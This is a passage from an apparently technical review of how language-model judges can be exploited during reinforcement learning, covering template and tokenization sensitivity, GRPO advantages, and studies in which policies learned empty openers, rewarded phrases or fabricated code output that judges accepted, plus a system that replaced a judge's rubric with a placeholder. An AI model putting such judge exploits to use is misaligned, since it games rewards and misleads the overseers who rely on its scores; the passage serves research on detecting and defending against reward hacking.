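| "(A" against "(B", at the same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
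| "A" against "B", after the stem "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The library's own score was no better than guessing. But comparing "True" with "False" worked about as well as using a stem, even though both words were extremely unlikely. On TriviaQA, this comparison beat all fourteen of the library's default methods that need only one answer, the best of which scored 0.815.

The library's score failed because a raw log probability also depends on the option mass, the combined probability of the label words, which can be lower when the answer is correct. Qwen3-4B tended to show this pattern on MMLU with "True" and "False", apparently because it put more probability on the letter it was about to write when its answer was correct. Llama 3 8B showed the opposite pattern, and the library's score did better than chance on that model. *TOPReward* uses the same kind of score, but its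 prompt is a direct question about whether a statement is true, so it may not have this fault, though its option mass is still worth measuring.

Low option mass is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove failure. The forecasts were also renormalised, and they were useless without a stem. The difference may be that on TriviaQA the model was already giving its verdict in other words, while in the forecasting task it was answering a different question. MMLU doesn't fit this explanation, because there the model was usually answering the quoted question, yet comparing "True" with "False" still worked. Only a test against known answers shows whether a particular low-mass score is useful.

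### What a forced choice falls back on

When a judge compares two responses, a low-mass reading can favor whichever came first. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked judges to name the better of two responses with a single character. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a label word was the most probable first token both times. For Qwen3-8B, this was 100 percent of pairs on LLMBar, which has short items, but 51 percent on JudgeBench, which has technical questions that encourage step-by-step work. Changing the JudgeBench labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the figure to 68 percent.

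In 924 cases, the Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a label word at least once. Comparing the two label words anyway picked whichever response was shown first, in both orders, in 827 of them (90 percent). When the judges could write out their reasoning, their verdict depended on the order in 48 percent of these cases.

Accuracy differed by less than a point between the two readings in seven of ten conditions, because the judges were close to chance on these pairs either way. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss that the judge is choosing by position.

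Video judges can have the same low option mass. In every test in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), the model GLM assigned under 1 percent of the probability to the labels A and B at the original reading position. The study found a usable position inside the answer box that GLM normally writes.

### How common the design is

Guo and colleagues also searched evaluation software for scorers that quote a question and then look for a different set of answers.

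- LM-Polygraph turns on P(True) in 23 of its 30 configurations.
- AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares responses to instructions, reads label probabilities in 12 of its 44 judge configurations, including the default for version 2.0.
- OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, has 131 configurations with a grading template for a language model. Of these, 27 quote a lettered question and take the first capital A or B in the judge's reply as the verdict.

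These counts show where the failure could occur, but they don't measure how often it does. At least 14 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions specify their own answer format, so most of its prompts may contain no competing instruction. When the researchers measured option mass with AlpacaEval's prompt on 64 items, the median was at least 0.94 for four of the seven models. Two of the other three had a separate problem with spaces.

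The OpenCompass judges aren't strictly slot-filling judges, because they write a reply. In OpenCompass' *LLM as Judge Evaluation*, A means correct and B means incorrect, so a judge that writes the letter of the right option can give the wrong verdict. Guo and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on 500 MMLU questions, each with one right and one wrong candidate answer. The judge made 23 errors in 1,000 verdicts, about 19 of them because of this clash of letters. When the researchers reordered the options so that the right option always had the letter of the wrong verdict, the judge gave the wrong verdict in 44 of 500 cases. When the right option was C or D, it did so once. Every reply in the standard order looked like a valid verdict, so a check for unreadable replies would have found nothing. The test used one small, older judge, and the prompt also included the right option's letter,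 which the model may have copied.

Some evaluation software is designed differently. In another toolkit, lm-evaluation-harness, none of 8,412 tasks that score a fixed set of answers quotes a question with its own answer instruction before asking a different question.

### Spaces and shared first tokens

A missing space in the prompt can also make a judge read the wrong token. The chat templates of Mistral and Falcon leave out the space before the reply, so the most probable token in the forecasting task was often a space. Adding the space to the prompt made a digit the most probable token on 63 of 64 items for Mistral.

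Adding the space to the label words instead can make things worse. G-Eval, a method for rating summaries from 1 to 5, ends its prompt with "Coherence:" and no space. On Qwen3-4B, the five digits had a median option mass of about 0.00001. Putting a space in front of each digit raised this to 0.994. But the tokenizer splits " 4" into a space and a 4, so all five ratings started with the same token and every summary got the same score. The labels " (A)" and " (B)" also shared a first token on all 11 models checked, while " yes" and " no" did not.

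The original G-Eval reading is another case where the label words had little total probability but the scores did not fail completely. Across seven models and four criteria, a digit was not the most probable token in any of the 44,800 readings. The correlation between the scores and human ratings ranged from about −0.06 to 0.63, depending on the model and criterion.

When a tokenizer has separate tokens for "D" and " D", the choice between them also affects the results. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on multiple-choice prompts ending in "Answer:". On MMLU, reading the letter together with its space raised accuracy for all 15 models, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and changed which model ranked first. On the HellaSwag benchmark, it raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy by more than 11 points.

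That result doesn't carry over to every chat judge, because the labels have to match what the model would write after the exact prompt used. On Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval's prompt ends in a line break, and the plain labels had a median option mass of about 1, while the same labels with a leading space had $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

This is harder to check through a commercial service. Gulati and Wunder note that one such service returns probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, so users can't see the probability of a label word ranked lower.

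### How the judged text can change the next word

The judged text also affects what the model is about to write. When Guo and colleagues replaced the quoted letter instruction with "Translate the passage into French", six of seven models did the translation, on 22 to 97 percent of items. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found similar confusion when models had to rewrite, proofread or translate text that itself looked like an instruction. In both studies the researchers chose the distracting text, and no model learned to write it for a reward.

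A policy's response also comes before the verdict slot in the prompt, so it could plausibly have the same effect. The policy's gain would depend on the form of the reward. If the reward is the log probability of Yes, raising the option mass increases the reward even if the ratio of Yes to No stays the same, and doubling the option mass adds 0.69.

If the reward is the renormalised score, raising the option mass alone does not increase it. But if a response shifts the judge's probability towards words other than the labels, the reward depends on which label word is more probable in what remains. In the forecasting task without a stem, the remaining probability strongly favoured one option, with 10 the most probable number on 187 to 236 of 240 passages, depending on the Qwen3 model. If a judge's remaining probability favoured Yes in the same way, such responses would pass regardless of quality,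 whereas training would discourage them if it favoured No.

Both routes are inferred from judges scoring fixed texts. The training runs by Lyu and colleagues don't test them, because the judges in those runs wrote out their verdicts and the reward came from that text. A direct test would record the option mass for every response during training and check whether it changes as the reward rises.

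## When a sensitivity is something a policy can exploit

A judge whose verdicts change with the template is unreliable, but that alone doesn't let a policy cheat it. To get from sensitivity to exploitation, four things have to be true:

1. The verdict depends on something other than the quality of the response.
2. The policy controls that something.
3. The policy sometimes produces it during training.
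4. The reward then makes the policy produce it more often.

The experiments with reworded templates and new label words support only the first of these. The judge's operator writes the template and picks the label words, so a policy can't exploit the judge's sensitivity to them by changing them. It may still be able to exploit sensitivity to features of its own response, and the template may affect which features those are.

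### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the one used in training. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

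$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the proxy and makes the real result worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never raise its score by switching to a set of rooms the owner likes less.

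This safe case disappears when the robot can choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score. Language models sample their words at random, so nearly any judge that makes mistakes is probably hackable in this sense. But the definition requires only that a bad trade exists. Training may not find it, and Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

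*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a policy that optimises a proxy as hacking if its true reward falls below that of a base policy. When the proxy is a judge's score, the natural base policy is the model before training. By that standard, a model that picks up a useless but rewarded phrase while getting better at mathematics isn't hacking. It is still partly hacking in the broader sense of raising the reward without doing the task, because some of its added reward comes from the phrase.

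### Who controls the template

A system being optimised has control over the judge's template when it can edit the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies contained no ratings and the software recorded a 3 for each one. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the placeholder prompt.

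A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning has no such access. There are two replies to this point, and both have some force.

A policy can exploit a fixed template without changing its wording. It can spend hundreds of training steps learning which responses do well under that wording. Wahi found that an optimisation loop moves towards a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. The training toolkit *AgentTune* (2026) picks the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't fit one fixed prompt.

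This reply shows that a policy can exploit a judge without controlling the template, but the policy still does so through a feature of its own responses. The judge doesn't have to be sensitive to wording. If it accepted a lone "{" under every possible wording, a policy could exploit that even though the verdict never changed.

The other reply is that the template affects which features of a response count. Yagubyan argues that the judge is the pair of model and prompt, not the model alone. In an example from *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a judge compared two programs, A and B, of which A was the correct one. Under a neutral prompt, it chose B despite B's inefficiency, on the grounds that A might be incorrect. Under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and favoured A, it treated B's inefficiency as decisive and chose A. Since the second prompt was designed to favour A, the example doesn't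 show that a neutral rewording would have the same effect.

Training provides more direct evidence. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for models that act through software tools, a policy learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls, and the judge wrongly accepted them. The exploit stopped after the researchers added a general style check. This check altered what the judge was asked to assess, which is a bigger change than a paraphrase, but the same feature of the response still earned a reward under one set of instructions and not under another.

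A new template can therefore raise or lower every response's margin by the same amount, or change how much some feature of the response counts. These changes affect training differently.

### An illustration with four responses

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a judge's verdict margin is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{margin} = \text{quality} + \text{template offset} + \text{surface effect}.$$

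Quality is what the judge is supposed to measure. The template offset is the same for every response. The surface effect comes from features that don't make the response better. A policy writes four responses to one question:

| Response | Quality | Surface effect | Margin with no offset | Margin with offset +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| B | −1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
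| C | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| D | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.9 |

Response B is worse than C, but it opens with a phrase that raises its margin by 0.8. The judge accepts only A when the template adds no offset, and accepts A, B and C when the template adds 0.6 to the margin. A study of rewording would report that the two templates disagree on half of the responses.

Whether this matters in training depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards. GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage*, which determines whether the update makes a response more or less likely and by how much. For a group of responses to the same question with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the formula

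$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. This is the *group-normalised advantage*. It is positive for responses that score above their group's average and negative for those that score below.

If the reward is the raw margin, the offset cancels. Adding 0.6 to every margin raises the mean from −0.3 to +0.3, so the mean-centred margins stay at +1.3, +0.1, −0.2 and −1.2. The standard deviation doesn't change either. The table shows the advantages for three kinds of reward.

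| Response | Raw margin, either template | Renormalised score, no offset | Renormalised score, +0.6 | Accept/reject, no offset | Accept/reject, +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.46 | +1.50 | +1.40 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| B | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.19 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| C | −0.22 | −0.29 | −0.19 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| D | −1.35 | −1.28 | −1.40 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

With accept-or-reject rewards, the offset makes training increase the likelihood of B and C instead of reducing it. B still needs its favoured phrase to pass, but the template, which the policy hasn't changed, determines whether that phrase is enough.

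When the reward is a probability, the offset only partly cancels, because it moves scores near 0.5 the most and so changes the gaps between responses. B's advantage rises from 0.08 to 0.19. If the reward is the log of the accepting word's raw probability, a template that doubles this probability for every response adds 0.69 to each reward, and this constant cancels.

The surface effect doesn't cancel in any of these cases, because only B has it. Without the favoured phrase, B's margin would be 0.5 below the group's average, and training on raw margins would make B less likely. With the phrase, B's margin is 0.1 above the average under both templates.

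A more lenient template doesn't always make exploitation easier. If a share $q$ of a group passes, each accepted response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. This is 1.73 when one response in four passes and 0.58 when three in four pass. With an offset of +1.6, all four would pass and the group would provide no training signal. Lyu and colleagues note that a pattern gains on average only when the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group as a whole.

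Dividing by the standard deviation also gives questions different weights. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) pointed this out and proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a small improvement on a question with pass rate $p$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50 percent and 3.3 at 90 percent. A template that makes the judge more lenient can therefore change which questions GRPO weights most, even if it favours no particular response.

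An offset that varies from question to question also cancels for raw margins, because each group contains answers to a single question. Studies of rewording therefore can't establish exploitability just by counting the verdicts that a new template changes. The changes may come from offsets that would disappear in training on margins, or from a change in how much certain features count. The preference for the letter A that Plaud and colleagues measured seems to be mostly an offset.

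### Whether the rest is only noise

Even changes that don't cancel may look harmless if they have no pattern. Sclar and colleagues couldn't improve a format step by step, and Subasic and colleagues found no feature of a prompt that predicted disagreement. If rewording changes individual verdicts at random, one might expect the errors to average out over thousands of training steps.

Random errors do behave that way. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, regardless of what they contain. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right answer $1 - \rho^-$. Gupta and Joshi point out that subtracting the group's mean removes $\rho^+$, which leaves a gap between right and wrong answers of

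$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

As long as $J$ is positive, right answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones, and the policy learns from a weaker signal. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added such errors to the unit tests used to reward a coding model. When both error rates rose from 5 to 30 percent, the best average reward during training fell only from 0.892 to 0.869, in one run per setting.

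But the paraphrase effects are random only across templates. Training normally uses one template, and with a fixed template, a slot-filling judge gives the same response almost exactly the same margin every time. The judge's error on that response is therefore stable, and a policy that repeats the response receives the same undeserved reward again.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed how much this difference can matter. They trained models on arithmetic using a reliable checker to which they had deliberately added errors. The table shows how often Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly after training. Before training, it answered correctly 20.6 percent of the time.

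| Error added to the checker | Correct answers after training (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 |

With the "python" rule, the model learned to write code-like text and make up the code's output. The rule's false-positive rate was very low at first because few responses contained the word, but the rule did far more harm than randomly accepting half of all wrong answers.

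The trigger also had to work reliably. When the "python" rule applied only 80 percent of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50 percent the models did not exploit it. This suggests that thresholding a slot-filling judge's score, rather than sampling its verdict, could turn a weak, unreliable advantage into a dependable one. If the judge gives Yes a renormalised score of 0.55, sampling accepts the response 55 percent of the time, while thresholding accepts it every time.

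Repeatability is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of exploitation. An error that affects one answer to one question is of little use to a policy that must answer thousands of others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a very small model that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of checker errors constant.

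Before training, wrong answers made up about 12.8 percent of the rewarded responses, averaged over problems. Training reduced this share to 2.5 percent when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 16.0 percent after training. One of the ten runs, at 56 percent, accounts for much of that average, and the median was 11 percent. At the next higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs with a shared wrong answer, by an average of 60 percentage points.

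This happens because one set of weights produces all the answers. When a wrong answer is rejected on one problem, its probability falls on the other problems too, and when it is accepted, its probability rises on them. In a test that gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

Whether the noise objection holds therefore depends on what causes a template's peculiar effects. A policy can learn them if they come from a feature that recurs across questions, such as an opening phrase or a layout. If they depend on the exact combination of question and answer, training may mostly suppress them. Studies that count changed verdicts don't show which kind of effect is more common. A study would have to record margins for many responses per question and check whether the same features raise the margin across questions.

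### Whether the policy ever writes it

A policy can't learn from a response it never produces. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training, so the faulty rule had no effect. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports a similar case with a real judge. Omni-Judge, a model made to grade mathematics, wrongly accepted certain short strings, but a policy with half a billion parameters never discovered them during training, so the weakness didn't affect it.

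A feature's starting frequency, or propensity, therefore matters as well as how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two to get a pattern's exposure. The other responses that contain the feature matter too. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing a phrase would have under a perfect checker. It is positive if responses with the phrase tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then made the checker accept any response containing a given phrase, in a separate training run for each of 51 phrases. Four of the results were:

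| Phrase | Responses containing it at the start (%) | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, but rewarding the first left the model doing mostly correct arithmetic, while rewarding the second taught it to repeat the prompt. The other two phrases were rarer. Rewarding "let me verify" did little damage because the model learned to answer correctly without using it. Unlike "let me verify", "add the first" came with correct answers, so training on correct arithmetic also made it more common. The reward for the phrase then stopped the model from improving further. A policy can therefore use a rewarded phrase more often because it is getting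 better at the task, and only later start using the phrase instead of doing the task.

### What counts as a handle

A *handle* is a feature of the response that the policy controls and that raises the verdict without making the response better. The definition is about cause. Take a response $r$, add the feature to get $r'$, and leave the rest alone. The feature is acting as a handle if

$$\text{margin}(r') > \text{margin}(r) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{quality}(r') \le \text{quality}(r).$$

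*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) ran tests of this kind. One test left the answer unchanged but added a note saying that 96 percent of previous reviewers had rated the response highly, so any rise in the score must come from the note. Features such as an authoritative tone are harder to add without changing anything else, so the study had a model rewrite the text and asked people whether the quality had changed. They saw no measurable difference.

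A policy can exploit a judge's sensitivity to length if the judge rewards padding. Padding is hard to separate from useful additions in ordinary data, since adding a missing step to a proof makes it both longer and better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, found that judges chose the longer of two responses in 64.9 percent of comparisons and people in 60.2 percent. On overall quality, judges and people differed by only 0.2 percentage points when the lengths were similar, but judges chose the longer response 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long. The longer responses also differed in content, so the extra preference may not be for length itself.

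The template can change the effect of length. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), the prompt told judges to ignore the length of a conversation. Total length then had a very small negative effect on their rankings, but conversations with longer individual turns still did better. The study didn't test the judges without this instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction helped. If longer turns didn't make the interviews better, a policy could have exploited the judges by writing fewer, longer turns.

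How easily a policy can exploit length also depends on how the judge's preference changes with length. Egashira and colleagues made their checker accept any response within a certain length range. In most runs the models never learned to hit the range reliably, and the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3. The rate was highest for a range around 300, close to the length the model settled on anyway. A judge whose margin rises steadily with every added sentence would probably be easier to exploit, because each small increase in length would increase the reward slightly.

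A confident tone may be a useful clue to correctness before training. If a model hedges more when it is wrong, a judge that favours confident responses will often be right, and its accuracy on a fixed test set may look good. But rewriting a wrong answer in a confident tone doesn't make it correct, and may make it more misleading. If the judge's margin rises anyway, a policy can exploit tone, and once it learns to sound confident all the time, tone no longer helps the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for this by rewriting pairs of responses so that the worse one has the superficial feature and the better one lacks it.

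Suppose the label words are Yes and No, and a response to a mathematics problem ends with "Yes, yes, yes". The words add nothing to the solution, so a policy can exploit them if they raise the judge's margin for Yes over No. They might do so simply by making Yes a more likely next word. In that case, the operator's choice of label words, which the policy doesn't control, would have created the weakness, and switching to True and False might remove it.

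The case is less clear when the question calls for a yes or no. If someone asks whether 17 is prime, "Yes" is correct, and removing it would make the response worse. The test has to change only the word and keep the answer, for instance by comparing "Yes" with "It is prime". If "Yes" gets a higher margin, the judge is responding to the word as well as the answer. Guo and colleagues found a related problem when the correct option's letter was also a verdict letter.

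If a program will read the answer from a box, putting the answer there makes the response better, so a policy that does this isn't exploiting the judge. If the task is only to solve the problem, a box adds nothing, and a policy can exploit a judge that gives boxed answers higher margins. Testing for exploitable sensitivities therefore requires first deciding what the task includes. Lyu and colleagues' hidden answer checker required a box, and it disagreed with a human check on 5 of 200 responses, all of them correct but unboxed.

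A feature can also be a handle without making the policy worse at the task, though handles do the most damage when they also get wrong answers accepted. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker rejected even correct answers if they were written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving at arithmetic. Writing in Chinese didn't make the answers any more correct, so it was a handle, but the checker still accepted only correct answers.

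## Responses that win approval without an answer

A handle is easiest to recognise in a response that contains nothing else. If a judge accepts a lone punctuation mark as the solution to a mathematics problem, the quality of the solution can't be the reason. Many judges accept such responses. Researchers have also tested adding irrelevant text to real answers, which usually changes fewer verdicts.

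### Stray phrases in few-shot cloze classifiers

In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found short phrases that made RoBERTa-large worse at filling blanks in ordinary prose. They then inserted these phrases into real inputs for classifiers built from the same model. They chose the phrases without using the classifiers or their training data. The phrases looked like leftover text from web pages, such as button labels and scraps of code, which had probably slipped into RoBERTa's training text.

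For each of six tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a cloze classifier under four templates, using 16 examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news. They also fine-tuned conventional classifiers, which have a new output layer instead of a blank, and found a separate set of phrases for them. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified texts for which at least one of three five-token phrases changed the verdict when inserted. The numbers in brackets give the spread across the four templates.

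| Task | Cloze, random words | Cloze, found phrases | Conventional, random words | Conventional, found phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7 (13.9) | 36.0 (21.2) | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Fake news | 12.8 (7.9) | 61.8 (23.9) | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Hate speech | 29.2 (16.9) | 51.1 (17.4) | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8.1 (5.4) | 43.7 (7.4) | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 33.0 (21.0) | 62.6 (21.6) | 10.8 | 12.0 |
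| News topics | 5.6 (4.5) | 43.9 (38.3) | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Average | 17.7 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

The discovered phrases changed about half of the cloze classifiers' correct verdicts, but barely did better than random words on conventional classifiers. This is probably because fine-tuning changes the hidden state that a cloze classifier reads less than the one a conventional classifier reads. A cloze classifier reads the state at the blank, which the pretrained model already uses to predict words, so fine-tuning on a few examples needs to adjust it only slightly. A phrase that disturbs the pretrained model's predictions at a blank can therefore still disturb the classifier's. A conventional classifier reads the state at a special token at the start of the text. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed this state drastically, so a phrase that had disturbed the old state had little effect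 on the new one.

Conventional classifiers are still vulnerable to other attacks, though these often need hundreds of queries to the finished classifier for each text. The comparison is also imperfect. The pretrained model predicts no useful word at the special token, so the researchers had to choose the phrases for conventional classifiers by a different standard. But even random words changed more than twice as many verdicts in cloze classifiers as in conventional ones, which suggests that the cloze format was less stable in general.

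The results differed widely between templates. For news topics, a spread of 38.3 around a mean of 43.9 suggests that the phrases worked on most texts under some templates and on few under others. For fake reviews, the ranges for found phrases and random words overlap, but the found phrases did better on all six tasks, which is stronger evidence that they outperform random words. The phrases were less effective on templates with wording of their own than on templates with only the text and the blank. Putting the blank before or after the text had no clear effect. More training examples also made the phrases less effective. The phrases also worked on classifiers built from BERT-large, a different pretrained model, where they changed about 41 percent of correct verdicts.

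A chat judge also takes its verdict from the model's ordinary word predictions, so it may inherit weaknesses in the same way. However, chat training alters a model far more than a few dozen examples do. The phrases changed correct verdicts in any direction, while a policy gains only from text that pushes the verdict towards acceptance.

### A training run that ended in empty openers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) accidentally found responses that win approval without giving an answer. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and classified the response as matching the reference or not. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while a measure of how far the policy had moved from its starting point rose sharply.

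The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.3 percent of them with the same two-word heading announcing a thought process, and wrote no thoughts after it. In nearly all of its other replies, it promised to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90 percent of these replies.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten fixed responses to see whether other judges had the same weakness. Four were punctuation marks or a blank space, and six were openers in four languages, such as a heading that introduces a solution. None answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The questions came from three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and AIME, in rising order of difficulty) and two general ones. Each general-purpose judge's template required a reply of only YES or NO, with NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete. The judges ran at temperature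 0, so their verdicts are close to a thresholded reading of the verdict slot and don't show how large the margins were.

They tested 12 judges. Two of these, which they had retrained to resist such responses, accepted fewer than 1 percent of them on average. The table shows the other ten. "Highest" is each judge's false-positive rate on its worst combination of response and benchmark.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest (%) |
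|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 |

The worst judges still agreed closely with humans on ordinary responses, so they weren't simply accepting everything. On 500 such responses, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.88, and Llama 3 70B's at 0.81. Validating either judge on normal answers would not have revealed that it accepted most empty ones.

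A low average can also hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted a blank space on 66.8 percent of MATH problems but a comma on only 1.6 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7 percent of the empty responses on one set of general questions and 28.2 percent on AIME. GPT-4o accepted a one-word English heading on 40.1 percent of GSM8K problems, but only 7.6 percent when "The" was added in front of it. Testing a judge with a few empty responses therefore can't rule out a weakness.

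### Larger judges and the question in the template

False-positive rates did not consistently fall as models got larger. In the Qwen2.5 family, the model with 0.5 billion parameters had the lowest rate, but its verdicts hardly agreed with GPT-4o's on normal answers. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low again at 7 and 14 billion, and rose at 32 and 72 billion. Llama 3 had nearly the same rate at 8 and 70 billion.

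Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. If the two match, the judge outputs YES even though the response contains no answer. The researchers noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally. This behavior would resemble the forecasting failure that Guo and colleagues found, in which models answered a quoted question before doing their assigned task.

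If that explanation is right, removing the question from the judge's prompt should reduce false positives. To test this, the researchers deleted the question from the template, leaving only the response and the reference answer. In a separate test, they kept the question but let the judge reason step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The table shows the false-positive rate, in percent, averaged over the ten empty responses.

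| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and voting | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and voting | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |

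Deleting the question from the judge's prompt nearly eliminated false positives on mathematics. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 87.6 percent of empty responses with the question included and none without it. The responses were identical, so the operator's choice of template determined whether a policy could have exploited them. However, deleting the question changes the prompt much more than a paraphrase does, and no comparable test shows how much rewording alone would change these rates.

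Removing the question from the template helped much less for Qwen2.5-72B on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, where the false positive rate was still 50.1 percent. The judge no longer had a question to solve, so solving it can't easily explain the remaining errors, and there must be at least one other cause. A judge may also need the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Zhao and colleagues measured only false positives with the shorter template, so their results don't show how many correct responses a judge would reject when using it. They recommend it for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere.

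Adding step-by-step reasoning and voting together had mixed effects. The average over the five benchmarks fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, from 80.6 to about 69 percent for one Llama 3 judge, and from 76.9 to about 42 percent for the other, but it rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting.

With reasoning, all four judges accepted far more empty responses on GSM8K, the easiest mathematics set, than on AIME, the hardest. Llama 3 8B accepted 77.9 percent on GSM8K and about 8 percent on AIME, compared with 79.1 and 82.0 percent without reasoning. This pattern is consistent with the judges solving the problems themselves, because they would reach the reference answer on most easy problems and few hard ones. Reading the judges' reasoning would test this more directly.

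### Judges trained to check answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested 16 judges on a wider range of worthless responses. The 13 kinds included stray symbols, gibberish, instructions aimed at the judge and confident claims that the answer is correct. The highest approval rate was 77.9 percent, from a small mathematics model judging responses that claimed to be correct and offered an explanation but did not work through the problem.

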